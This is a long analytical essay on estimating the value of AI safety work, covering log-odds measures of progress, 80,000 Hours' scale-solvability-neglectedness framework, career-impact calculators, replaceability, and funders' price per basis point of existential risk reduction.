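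A record of past attempts helps in judging tractability, although it can be hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality and can also think up new ones. When an approach fails, the person can't tell whether it was a bad idea or the problem is hard. A failed technique for controlling AI would probably raise most people's estimate of the risk in either case. But the failure is a reason to fund a different technique if the first was just a bad idea, and it may be a reason to spend the money elsewhere if the problem is hard.

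The problem might also be impossible. In the comments on Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first essay in Cotton-Barratt's series, an imagined engineer gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible, then less than 10% after working on it for a while without success. Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the value of the work by the current probability that the problem is solvable.

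In the single-problem example from the previous section, $10 billion had an even chance of buying a solution. Suppose the world has spent that much without success, so the risk is 20% if all work stops today. If a solution certainly exists, cutting the risk by another basis point costs about $46 million, as before. If there was originally a 25% chance that no solution exists, the failure so far raises that chance to 40%, and the cost is $77 million. If the chance was originally 90%, it is now about 95%, and the cost is around $875 million. The cost varies nineteenfold across the three cases, even though the risk is 20% in each.

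Tractability can also differ between approaches to the same risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field and spent much of its history on technical research. In a 2024 strategy update, it said it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. MIRI's very high estimate of the risk evidently didn't persuade it that more technical work was the best response.

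### Measuring progress in log-odds

If a fixed fraction is a poor assumption, a fixed shift in the log-odds is a natural alternative. The log-odds of a probability p are ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% has log-odds of zero, 5% has −2.94 and 95% has +2.94. Turning the formula round gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), and the slope of this S-shaped curve is p(1 − p). A small shift δ therefore changes the probability by about

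p(1 − p) × δ

A small fixed drop in log-odds reduces the probability of catastrophe most when the risk is near 50%, and by about the same small amount at 5% and 95%. The table compares work that removes a tenth of the risk with work that lowers the log-odds by 0.1, which cuts the odds of catastrophe by about a tenth.

| Risk beforehand | Removing a tenth of the risk | Lowering the log-odds by 0.1 (approximate) |
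|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 basis points | 10 basis points |
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | 48 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |

At low levels of risk the two assumptions give nearly the same result, so someone who believes in constant log-odds shifts can use a fixed fraction as a shortcut. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk estimate rises, and at 99% the two assumptions differ by a factor of about a hundred.

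Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, popularized log-odds as a measure of progress in a partly joking 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at controlling AI, so even doubling the chance of survival would leave it at roughly 0%. To stay motivated, he proposed measuring "dignity" in the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds. One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but raises a 1% chance only to about 2%. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where a given gain in log-odds raises the probability most, and had partly burned himself out.

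Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disliked most of the post but liked its use of log-odds. He imagined a research breakthrough that would lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and might lower Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would value it ten times as much as Yudkowsky if they measured in percentage points, but both would count it as roughly one bit in log-odds. Log-odds therefore separate disagreement about how much the research helps from disagreement about how high the risk is without it.

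Christiano also gave a reason to expect constant shifts. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold. If the quality it will reach follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fat tails), and extra work moves the whole distribution upwards, then each unit of improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival, wherever the threshold lies. This doesn't determine how many dollars or researchers one unit of improvement takes.

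Another reply showed why log-odds make a bad final goal by comparing a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble gives a higher overall chance, 0.55%, but its average log-odds correspond to only about 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. Yudkowsky answered that log-odds are a guide for the short term, when people expect many more chances to improve their position, and that absolute probability is what counts in the long run. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts maximising log-odds for the sake of argument but objects to the mindset as demotivating.

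A funder can use log-odds to describe what a project does, but still has to convert the effect back into basis points to value it. Log-odds also don't let a funder infer tractability from the no-effort risk alone. The best possible effort shifts the log-odds by 0.11 in the world where it lowers risk from 90% to 89%, but by 1.65, about 15 times as much, in the world where it lowers risk from 5% to 1%.

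### Can the size of a problem outweigh its tractability?

Thomas Kwa's argument about tractability is the best reason to think that the level of risk still matters. Kwa's benchmark is a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double the resources spent on it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that even on very hard projects, such as starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the benchmark, and such problems are rare. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

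The sizes of problems vary more than that. Kwa notes that many alignment researchers put the risk from AI at around 30%, while Ord gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, a 300-fold difference. Even if work on nuclear war were a hundred times more tractable, doubling the effort on AI would still remove three times as much risk. To put nuclear war first, someone would have to argue that AI is an exceptional case or that it already receives much more work.

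This is a fair point about comparisons between causes, but it helps much less with comparisons between estimates of AI risk. A 90% risk is only 18 times as large as a 5% risk, and a 99% risk is only 99 times as large as a 1% risk. Differences in tractability within Kwa's range can cancel either gap. The range also implies very different costs for reducing risk. Suppose the expected-path risk is 10% and the world will spend $10 billion anyway. A second $10 billion would remove 10 basis points at the bottom of the range and 1,000 at the top, so the average cost per basis point would be $1 billion at the bottom and $10 million at the top.

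Kwa's range also depends on roughly logarithmic returns, on the problem being soluble, and on somebody having a plan of attack. An older formula of Cotton-Barratt's shows why the last two matter so much. He writes tractability as

k = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here z is the money spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches a larger total y. The factor θ allows for the possibility that success is out of reach at anything like the present level of spending. The logarithm keeps the range narrow, as in the fusion example, but p and θ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Cotton-Barratt's examples are a perpetual motion machine, where p is tiny, and sending people to other stars, where θ is tiny.

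Much of the argument about AI risk concerns these two factors. Some people doubt that anyone can control an AI far more capable than humans, which would make p small. Others may think that useful research has to wait for more advanced systems, which would make θ small today. Time is also a difficulty. Kwa's test is based on what humanity could do with a thousand times the resources, but a catastrophe could happen before anyone has a chance to use them.

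There may also be no known way to attack the problem. Kwa cites the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation because they had no way to attack it. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that MIRI said much the same about the core problem of AI risk. So some of the highest estimates of the risk come from people who think AI may be one of Kwa's exceptions. Multiplying MIRI's estimate of the risk by an ordinary tractability would mean accepting MIRI's view of the risk but not its view of tractability.

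Kwa's argument still has some force for a person who knows little about AI. If they have no reason to think tractability is lower where the risk is higher, a higher risk should raise their estimate of the value of safety work. They can reasonably start with that higher value and adjust it when they learn why the risk estimate is high.

### Do precise risk figures matter?

If the slope matters so much, arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 50% might seem pointless. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* takes roughly this position. It argues that no other existential risk exceeds 1%, so any AI risk above 1% is enough to put AI first. It also argues that the list of worthwhile safety projects probably wouldn't look much different at 1% than at 99%, since people need to try as many approaches as they can in either case.

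A commenter who works on prioritisation reported the opposite experience, and would prefer robust, widely credible risk estimates to billions of dollars for reducing risk. Such estimates help funders set budgets across causes, and can determine whether an action is good or bad. For instance, someone deciding whether to race a rival to advanced AI has to weigh the danger of an accident against the danger that the rival will misuse the technology. The estimates also affect how long companies will delay a product to test it.

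The author replied that knowing how much anyone can change the risk would be more useful, and compared a fall from 10% to 1% with a fall from 99% to 90%. The author described both as a tenfold increase in the expected value of the future. That is true only of the second, where the chance of survival rises from 1% to 10%. In the first it rises from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. Still, both falls remove 9 percentage points of risk and are the same size in log-odds, so the author is right that they are equally valuable if surviving is worth the same in both cases. Another commenter added that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because one has to multiply the size of the risk by the change one can make.

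In the discussion of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the person who posted Yudkowsky's essay suggests that most people should give a range instead of a single number, and be no more precise than their calibration allows. Nobody in the exchange disputes that order-of-magnitude differences can matter, and few people can justify much more precision than that.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different decisions in mind. A donor choosing between two safety projects needs to know which one lowers the risk more per dollar, and may well make the same choice whether the baseline risk is 5% or 50%. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs to know the absolute reduction in risk. If a grant shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, it removes about five times as much risk at a 50% baseline as at 5%. A government deciding whether to let a company build a more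 powerful system needs to know the probability of disaster itself, and the difference between 1% and 50% could easily reverse its decision.

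## How do career advisors estimate the value of one more person?

80,000 Hours estimates how much one more person would lower the probability of catastrophe by multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness. This is the best-known method, and it is a more precise version of a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving created.

### Why the three factors multiply

Each factor in the framework is a ratio:

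scale = good done / share of the problem solved

solvability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources

neglectedness = proportional increase in resources / extra person

If we multiply scale, solvability and neglectedness, the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. For AI risk, that good is the fall in the probability of catastrophe. Solvability refers to the remaining problem, so the matching figure for scale is the expected-path risk.

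The quantities differ enormously between problems. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. 80,000 Hours therefore uses logarithmic scores, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the quantities. A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and 14 if solving it would lower the risk by 1 point. It scores 8 for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full-time, and 6 if 1,000 do. It scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve the problem, 6 if that would solve a tenth of it, and 4 if it would solve a hundredth. A 10% chance of solving everything counts the same as certainly solving a tenth.

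### An early profile with numbers for everything

Around 2017, Robert Wiblin wrote a profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, which the news site American Security Today republished. The profile includes a number for every factor.

| Factor | Wiblin's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years | 15 |
| Neglectedness | $10 million of funding a year | 8 |
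| Solvability | Doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk | 4 |

The scores add up to 27. According to 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 28 means one extra person lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. A total of 27 means a reduction smaller by a factor of the square root of ten (about 3.2), or roughly 0.0003 percentage points per person.

We can check this without the scores. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on the problem, so one more person increased the workforce by about 1%. A scale score of 15 is halfway between 14 and 16, which corresponds to a risk of 3.2%. The direct calculation is

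3.2% × 1% × 1/100 = 0.00032 percentage points

or about three chances in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that is worth about 25,000 lives in expectation. The two methods agree because the conversion table does the same multiplication, so the check confirms the arithmetic but not the inputs.

Several details could change the estimate a little. The 3.2% is the logarithmic midpoint of Wiblin's range, but the benefit is proportional to the risk itself. If 1% and 10% are equally likely, the average risk is 5.5% and the benefit rises to 0.00055 percentage points. 80,000 Hours also thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case the first of 100 extra people achieves about 44% more than simple division gives. The estimate could also be too high, because Wiblin's range was for "a serious catastrophe", while the scale score measures extinction,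 which is presumably less likely.

The value also depends on how long the extra person stays. The estimate of 0.0003 points is for someone who works for as long as the doubling would last, and somebody who leaves after a year contributes much less.

The 1% estimate for solvability is the weakest input. 80,000 Hours considers solvability typically the hardest factor to score, and usually relies on judgement when a problem needs new techniques. Wiblin wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow. Moving the estimate one step down or up the scoring table, to 0.1% or 10%, changes the final answer tenfold.

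### The later profiles drop the solvability figure

Hilton's 2022 replacement, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put the risk at about 10% and 2020 spending at about $50 million. It estimated that there were 300 workers, with a 90% confidence interval from about 100 to about 1,500. Hilton called the problem "moderately tractable" but didn't say what share of it a doubling would solve.

Suppose Wiblin's 1% still applied. One more person in 2022 would then lower the risk by

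10% × 1% × 1/300 = 0.00033 percentage points

which is almost exactly the earlier answer, because the estimates of the risk and of the workforce had both roughly tripled. Hilton's interval for the workforce alone allows anything from 0.00007 to 0.001 points. The words "moderately tractable" allow a wider range still, since problems within Kwa's hundredfold range of tractability could all plausibly fit them.

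In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* replaced Hilton's profile. It cites a count of 1,100 workers, which covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety, and estimates that the true number is a few thousand. 80,000 Hours is now "optimistic" about tractability and lists many research and policy approaches that might help. It also notes that most respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. But it still gives no figure for what a doubling would achieve, and it lists other people's estimates of the risk instead of giving a single one.

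Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also estimates a few thousand workers. She calls the work "tractable but neglected", partly because people choose how to design and deploy AI and so have some influence over the outcome. She doesn't put a number on tractability either. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter on the same site (80,000 Hours), estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

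If we keep the 10% risk and the 1% per doubling but assume 3,000 workers, one more person lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points, a tenth of the 2022 answer. If the 1% still refers to doubling the total workforce, dividing by 1,100 instead would be the kind of mismatch Vaintrob describes and would overstate each person's value almost threefold.

80,000 Hours argues that even a low chance of success can justify more work, unless one thinks the risk is extremely difficult to reduce. We can estimate how difficult by comparing a career in AI safety with donating $20,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for $4,000, which would save 200 lives. With a 10% risk and 3,000 workers, the career saves more living people in expectation if doubling the workforce would remove at least 0.08% of the risk. That is a low bar, which supports 80,000 Hours' argument. With the superforecasters'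 0.38% risk, however, doubling the workforce would have to remove about 2% of it, twice Wiblin's estimate.

### Dividing the whole field's impact by its members

Jordan Taylor, who was considering a career in the field, built a spreadsheet model in 2022 and described it in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*. The model starts with the chance that the whole research community averts a disaster that would otherwise happen. Taylor put this at 10% in some scenarios, then divided it by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each would get credit for averting 0.01% of the risk.

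One reader objected that this gives the average impact instead of the marginal one, since 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. Taylor agreed and added a correction that assumes each new researcher contributes slightly less than the one before, with contributions declining exponentially. The user sets the rate of decline by saying what would happen if the community were half its size.

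If half the researchers would achieve a share h of what all of them achieve, and q = (1 − h)/h, then on such a curve the next researcher is worth

−2 ln(q) × q² / (1 − q²)

times the average. If half the researchers would achieve 60% as much, the next person is worth about 65% of the average. The figure drops to 38% if they would achieve 70% as much, and to 5% if they would achieve 90%. So the answer depends heavily on a question that few people could answer with any confidence.

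The same reader suggested a simpler method, which assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk, perhaps 5–10%. If effort is proportional to the number of researchers, the next person after 1,000 removes between 0.007% and 0.015% of the risk. That is close to Taylor's original average, but only because 5–10% per doubling is fairly generous. Seven doublings at that rate would remove 30–52% of the risk, whereas Taylor assumed that the whole community removes 10%.

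Taylor concluded that AI safety work looks tremendously valuable unless someone is confident that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway. That conclusion rests largely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Another reader pointed out that those people count equally in favor of preventing engineered pandemics, so they are no reason to choose AI over other existential risks. Taylor accepted this, having compared AI safety only with something like an ordinary academic career.

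Estimates of this kind can vary widely even within one piece of work. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* has a low case in which a researcher needs a year to save one life and a middle case in which a researcher needs five minutes. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, these differ by a factor of 24,000. A factor of 250 comes from the assumed effect of the field on the risk, which is a 1% chance of a 1% cut in the low case and a 50% chance of a 5% cut in the middle case.

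### A student's calculator

In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to set a minimum value for a career in AI safety, using assumptions meant to be sceptical. The student estimated that a new researcher does as much good as someone who donates $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities.

The student assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 0.75% and that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts that risk by 5%, a figure that originated in the reader's comment on Taylor's model. The researcher graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people) makes the career irrelevant. They produce 0.3 times as much as an average researcher for the first two years and 0.7 times as much after that. The total is 2 ×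 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

The whole field's total is about 15,000 researcher-years, roughly what 1,100 people would accumulate in seven years if their number grew by 21% a year. The student therefore compares the newcomer's work with the work the field is expected to do. Finally, the calculator counts only 30% of the newcomer's work, on the assumption that the rest would have happened anyway.

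Averting the catastrophe saves about 90 billion people in this model. The student assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some other reason, which implies 3.3 billion / 0.02 = 165 billion future people. The student also assumes a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is permanent, so the total is half of those future people plus the 8 billion alive today.

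These inputs are enough to redo the calculation:

1. The newcomer adds log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000) = 0.000164 doublings of effort.
2. This removes 1 − 0.95^0.000164, or 0.00084%, of the risk.
3. Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% share gives a reduction in the probability of catastrophe of 1.9 in 100 million.
4. Multiplying by 90 billion people gives about 1,700 lives.
5. At GiveWell's cost of about $4,000 per life, that is worth $6.8 million.

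The student's total is $13.6 million, exactly twice the $6.8 million. To convert it to an annual donation, the student first accounts for the chance that advanced AI makes malaria donations less valuable, either by ending poverty soon or by killing the children the donations saved. On average a donation keeps 74% of its value, so matching $13.6 million takes $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million a year for 3.6 years. The same steps convert $6.8 million to about $2.5 million a year.

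A cut of 10% per doubling instead of 5% would explain most of the difference, so the spreadsheet may not use the setting that the post describes. Lowering the cut from 5% to 3% should reduce the result by about two-fifths, but in the post's sensitivity test the result falls by four-fifths, from $5.1 million to $1 million a year.

The next table starts from the recalculated $2.5 million and changes one input at a time.

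| Input | Student's value | Alternative | Equivalent donation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.75% | 0.38% | $1.3 million |
| | | 25% | $85 million |
| Risk removed per doubling | 5% | 1% | $0.5 million |
| | | 10% | $5.2 million |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 8 billion | $0.23 million |
| Share that wouldn't have happened anyway | 30% | 10% | $0.85 million |
| | | 100% | $8.5 million |
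| Output while employed | 1.7 average years | 3.6 average years | $5.4 million |

The 25% is included because the student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was below even its lowest individual forecast. The student couldn't find the source of the 0.75%, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. 0.75% is still reasonable as a sceptical assumption, since it lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

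The number of people at stake matters almost as much. If only people alive today are counted, the $2.5 million falls to about $230,000 a year, which a very successful entrepreneur or banker could donate. The comparison also includes future generations in the value of AI safety but not in the value of malaria nets, although a child who survives malaria may have descendants too.

According to the student, rejecting AI safety as a career requires holding many sceptical beliefs at once. But the inputs are multiplied together, so modest doubts about several of them can greatly reduce the estimate. Halving five inputs reduces it 32-fold, from $2.5 million to about $80,000 a year. One extreme belief can also be enough to reject the career, because the value is zero if research doesn't lower the risk and negative if research does more harm than good. The calculator leaves out the possibility of harm.

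The extra person in the student's calculator lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1/170 as much as the extra person in Wiblin's profile. The lower risk and the 30% share explain some of this, but the main reason is the size of the field. Wiblin's extra person joins about 100 others, while the calculator's contributes 1/8,800 of all the work the field will ever do. The calculator partly offsets this by assuming that each doubling removes 5% of the risk instead of 1%.

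The student's alternative to AI safety was to start companies and donate the profits. Several readers noted that such a donor could fund AI safety instead of malaria nets. On Hilton's figures, the field spent very roughly $170,000 a year per worker, so a donor who gave that much could pay for about one more worker if a suitable person were available. For anyone who already accepts the case for AI safety, $170,000 is a much more relevant threshold than $5.1 million.

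### Replaceability

80,000 Hours' three factors give the value of adding a person to the field, but accepting a job may not add anyone. If the employer would otherwise have hired somebody else, the new employee's real contribution is the difference they make compared with that person. A simple formula is

contribution = a − r × (b − c)

where a is the new employee's output and r is the chance that somebody else would have filled the job. The runner-up would have produced b in the job and produces c in other safety work after losing out.

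Suppose a = 1, r = 80%, b = 0.9 and c = 0. The contribution is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, close to the calculator's 30%. If the runner-up finds other safety work and produces half as much there, c is 0.45 and the contribution rises to 0.64. So replaceability reduces a newcomer's impact less when rejected candidates stay in the field.

The student calls the 30% a judgement call and doubts that anyone can measure it. As evidence that newcomers aren't fully replaceable, the student notes that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. But if both trends continue, the number of applicants per researcher will grow by 44% a year, which should make it easier for employers to find a replacement. The figures would support the student's view only if few of the extra applicants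 were good enough to hire.

The value of one more person has probably changed over time. Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers in about 2017, when one more capable person probably added to the field. In 2022, Taylor still thought replaceability was much less of a worry in alignment than in most fields, because there was so much room to grow. But Hilton noted in the same year that the field had few senior people to mentor newcomers. Where mentors are scarce, a new trainee may take a place that someone else would have used, while an experienced person who can supervise others may create several places. Someone who founds an organisation can also create jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist.

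### Personal fit

80,000 Hours adds as many as four points for personal fit, which covers how motivated somebody is and how likely they are to excel. Four points is a factor of 100. It justifies such a wide range by noting that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median.

The student's productivity data show a narrower spread. In a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, about a fifth of the tenured staff produced half of the output, or 2.5 times the average per person. The less productive half produced only 15%, or 0.3 times the average, which is the source of the student's figure for new graduates. So the top fifth produced about eight times as much per person as the bottom half. These figures measure academic output, and the value of AI safety research could be more or less concentrated.

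Taylor points out that people who don't yet know how good they will be should use the mean researcher's impact, not the median, to estimate their own. A few exceptional people pull the mean up, and a newcomer might be one of them. People who already have evidence about their ability should use it. A reader told Taylor that a history of published research or a place in a top PhD programme implies a much higher expected impact. The reader also thought that personal fit might matter more than scale and neglectedness.

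Fit and replaceability also interact, so multiplying everybody's output by the same 30% can mislead. In the earlier example, the runner-up would produce 0.9 and has an 80% chance of getting the job. A candidate who produces 3 therefore contributes 3 − 0.72 = 2.28, about eight times as much as a candidate who produces 1, despite having only three times the output. A candidate who produces 0.5 contributes −0.22, because they have probably kept a better person out of the job. Employers try to avoid such hiring mistakes, but a candidate who suspects they are the weaker choice has little reason to expect a large impact.

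A donor's dollar buys the same research whoever earned it, so 80,000 Hours considers personal fit less important for people who plan to donate than for researchers or entrepreneurs. When someone is choosing a career, fit can change which problem ranks higher. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' scores differ by at least four points, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. Exceptional fit for one problem and poor fit for the other could cancel even a four-point gap.

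## How do funders put a price on a unit of risk reduction?

A funder choosing among proposals has to decide how much to pay for a given reduction in risk. The usual measure is the cost per basis point of risk reduction, and the funding bar is the highest cost per basis point the funder will accept.

Linch Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%…*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much funders should pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point, and explained why an answer would be useful. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or 0.01 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, removing that risk completely would be worth only $1 million. Ord's figure for climate change is about one in a thousand, or 10 basis points, so the most anyone should pay to remove it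 is $1 billion. Both caps depend on whether $100 million is the right price.

### Three meanings of a price

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) distinguishes three questions that funders can answer with a price per basis point. Sempere wrote the analysis for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it. The table applies the three questions to a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, each of whom would lose 40 years of life.

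| Question | Calculation | Price of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| What are the saved lives worth? | 800,000 lives × 40 years × $50,000 to $100,000 a year | $1.6–3.2 trillion |
| What price would match global health giving? | 800,000 lives × $5,000 | $4 billion |
| What is the cheapest reduction the budget can buy? | Money spent on the best available projects ÷ basis points they remove | Depends on the projects |

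Sempere uses headphones to illustrate the difference between what something is worth and what one should pay for it. He once estimated that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health. He would probably pay $6,000 if he had to, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. A thing's value sets the most he would pay for it, but the price he should accept depends on what else is for sale.

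Suppose a funder can remove a basis point of risk for every $50 million it spends on good projects, and has more such projects than it can fund. A $1 billion project that removes one basis point would return four times its cost if removing a basis point is worth $4 billion. But the same $1 billion would remove 20 basis points elsewhere, so funding the project means removing 19 fewer.

The same confusion can lead funders to overvalue a small organisation. If a research group spends $500,000 and removes a thousandth of a basis point of risk, its work is worth $4 million at the global health price, eight times what it cost. But at $50 million per basis point, a funder could have bought the same reduction for $50,000, a tenth of what the group spent. Sempere suspects that this mistake has led people to overvalue many projects aimed at protecting the long-term future.

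The global health price is still the right one for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. Many large funders have already made that choice by giving each cause its own budget. A commenter on *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* points out that such a funder should set a separate bar for each. If too few projects in one cause meet its bar, the funder can save the rest of that budget for later.

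Several answers to Zhang's question were based on global health prices. One reader multiplied 7 billion people by $5,000 and took a ten-thousandth of the total, which gives $3.5 billion. Sempere's answer at the time was $70 billion, because he counted $5,000 per person for every future year, with each year worth 5% less than the one before, which multiplies the total by 20. With a discount rate of 0.01% and slightly larger inputs, the same formula gives $100 trillion for one basis point, about a year of the world's economic output. Sempere later wrote that figures like these hardly constrain anyone, because funders can probably buy a basis point of risk reduction for much less.

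### The value of the last dollar

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took a different approach, which Ajeya Cotra described in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra worked on the foundation's "last dollar" project as a senior research analyst. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation gives away will be its least valuable one. Each dollar spent today leaves one less to give at the end, so the foundation should fund everything that does more good than its last dollar would and save the rest of its money.

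The foundation can use this rule to decide both what to fund and when, provided it knows what its last dollar will buy. It has a reasonable idea of this in global poverty. The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to people roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, and there are so many of them that Open Philanthropy couldn't give away enough to reduce the value of further transfers by much. Cotra looked for a similar project in existential risk, one that could absorb a very large sum without returns falling off.

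She chose biosecurity over AI because biological research is expensive and employs many people, whereas the AI safety field was so small that the foundation might not have found enough people to fund. The imagined programme would cut the time between discovering a new virus and distributing a vaccine or antiviral drug to a few weeks, down from several months to a year. It would pay for stockpiles, faster detection and vaccines that each work against a whole family of viruses.

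Cotra assumed that the world would develop this ability eventually, so the money only brings it forward. If the programme delivers it in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit is a share of one year's pandemic risk. For example, if that risk is two basis points a year and the technology would halve it, having it a year earlier removes one basis point of risk. The dates and risk figures in this example are made up, because Cotra gave only the result, about $200 trillion per world saved. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point.

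Cotra considered this quite good, since $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's economic output. The estimate was also meant to be conservative, because Open Philanthropy would probably spread its money over several areas and thought AI work was more cost-effective than the vaccine programme. So $20 billion is the price of a fallback, and the foundation expected its actual spending to reduce more risk per dollar.

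The figure confused Zhang, who thought marginal grants were buying risk reduction far more cheaply. He also asked why a pessimistic estimate of the last dollar would be useful. The foundation can use the estimate to reject anything that costs more than $20 billion per basis point, but not to judge whether a project at $1 billion per basis point is better or worse than the true last dollar. For that, the foundation would need to know how much better than the fallback its last dollar could plausibly be.

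Other readers replied that Open Philanthropy had wanted to know whether it could spend a huge sum on existential risk without the returns falling to nothing. One of them said that even $20 billion per basis point easily beats global health. Zhang calculated that this comes to $25,000 per life if we count only people alive today, about five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. The vaccine programme therefore beats the nets only for someone who gives substantial weight to future generations, and the reader conceded the point.

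At the time of the interview, Cotra had started a second estimate, this time for AI. She planned to consider ten projects that each take a tenth of the money, instead of one enormous project, and to aim for a best guess rather than a conservative one.

### Estimates of the going rate

Zhang's own answer to the question was a sliding scale:

| Cost per basis point | Zhang's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
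| $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is robust |
| $300 million | Lean towards funding it if it can't wait, otherwise do more research |
| $1 billion | Lean slightly against, but pay for research and early work |
| Far above $10 billion | Don't fund it, with a few exceptions |

People often quote a bar of $100 million to $1 billion per unit of risk reduction. Zhang got the lower figure by working backwards from one unnamed project that people had recently come to think was worth funding. He then raised the price for two reasons. He might have been too optimistic about how much risk the project removes, in which case grantmakers were already accepting a higher price than he thought. He also expected funders to have more money, which would let them accept more expensive projects.

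Zhang's figure therefore mostly describes what funders were already willing to pay. This is some evidence about the right price if they choose well, but it can't show whether they do. In 2022 Zhang called the numbers off-the-cuff and worried that other people would build on them. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa had already used Zhang's estimate to derive prices for many other things in effective altruism. When later estimates agree with Zhang's, it's worth checking whether they were derived from it.

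Another respondent assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants that save a life for $4,250. This implies a price of $34 million to $340 million per basis point, counting only the 800,000 lives a basis point represents. The respondent called this the wrong method because it assumes the cost-effectiveness it should be estimating.

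Another began with $50 million per basis point for well-directed money and $100 million for typical spending. They then imagined the reverse trade, in which existing organisations would lose $100 million in exchange for one basis point of risk reduction. That seemed a terrible deal, so they halved both figures. People asked for a price they would comfortably pay may name one that is too high, and imagining the reverse trade is an easy way to check.

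The most informative answer came from a respondent who imagined the effective altruism movement losing part of an assumed $50 billion and estimated existential risk over the next 100 years at each level of funding. These estimates roughly show how risk changes with the movement's funding. The last column below is derived from them.

| Money left | Existential risk | Cost per basis point since the previous row |
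|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | |
| $30 billion | 12% | $60 million |
| $40 billion | 10.8% | $83 million |
| $45 billion | 10.35% | $111 million |
| $48 billion | 10.13% | $136 million |
| $50 billion | 10% | $154 million |

The whole $50 billion reduces risk by 7 percentage points, at an average cost of $71 million per basis point. The last $2 billion costs $154 million per basis point, more than twice the average, and the respondent correctly used that figure as the bar. They also suspected that most current grants were better value than this, as we should expect if funders choose the best projects first. The inputs are guesses, but the method estimates the right quantity, the change in risk from a small change in total spending.

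### Dividing all the money by all the risk

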